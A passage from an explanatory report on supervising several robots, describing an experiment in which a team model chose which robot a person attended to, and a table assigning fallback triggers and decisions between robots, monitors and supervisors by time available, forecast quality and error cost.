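The researchers then used a model of the team to choose which robot each person should attend to next. The model had predicted a large improvement, but the 12 participants scored no better than when they chose for themselves. They took 1.6 seconds longer with each robot, partly because they had to work out what a robot they hadn't chosen was doing. Even a more sensitive mouse wheel had made the predictions less accurate, because it let people search a map faster. The researchers concluded that such models should guide supervisors'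 choices rather than make them, and eight participants preferred the version that only made suggestions.

The table below counts robots as "few" if the supervisor can usually respond before a waiting robot gets into trouble, and "many" otherwise, because the cutoff depends on the robots and the task. The table's recommendations follow from the calculations and cases above, but no experiment has compared them directly.

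| Time available | Forecast | Costlier error | Robots per supervisor | Who should hold the trigger and the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | Any | Losing the robot | Any | A separate monitor triggers a prewritten fallback |
| Minutes | Ranks missions well, known bias | Either | Many | The robot decides, with a corrected trigger; the supervisor can veto |
| Minutes | Ranks missions well, unknown bias | Losing the robot | Few | The robot proposes; the supervisor decides and logs the outcome |
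| Minutes | Ranks missions well, unknown bias | Losing the robot | Many | The robot turns back below a raised trigger; the supervisor tests a few of these missions |
| Minutes | Unreliable | Losing the robot | Few | The supervisor decides from independent information while the robot waits safely |
| Minutes | Unreliable | Losing the robot | Many | Prewritten rules use direct measurements, such as tilt or water depth |
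| Minutes | Unreliable | Abandoning the mission | Any | The robot continues by default, with a monitor to stop it |
| Hours | Any | Either | Any | A person makes the plan, and uses the forecast only if its record is good |

A robot can move from one row to another during a mission. While the water is still low, the inspection robot can wait several minutes for its supervisor to look at the corridor. Once the water is about to reach the robot's electronics, the robot has only seconds, and the monitor should send it to higher ground even if the supervisor hasn't answered.
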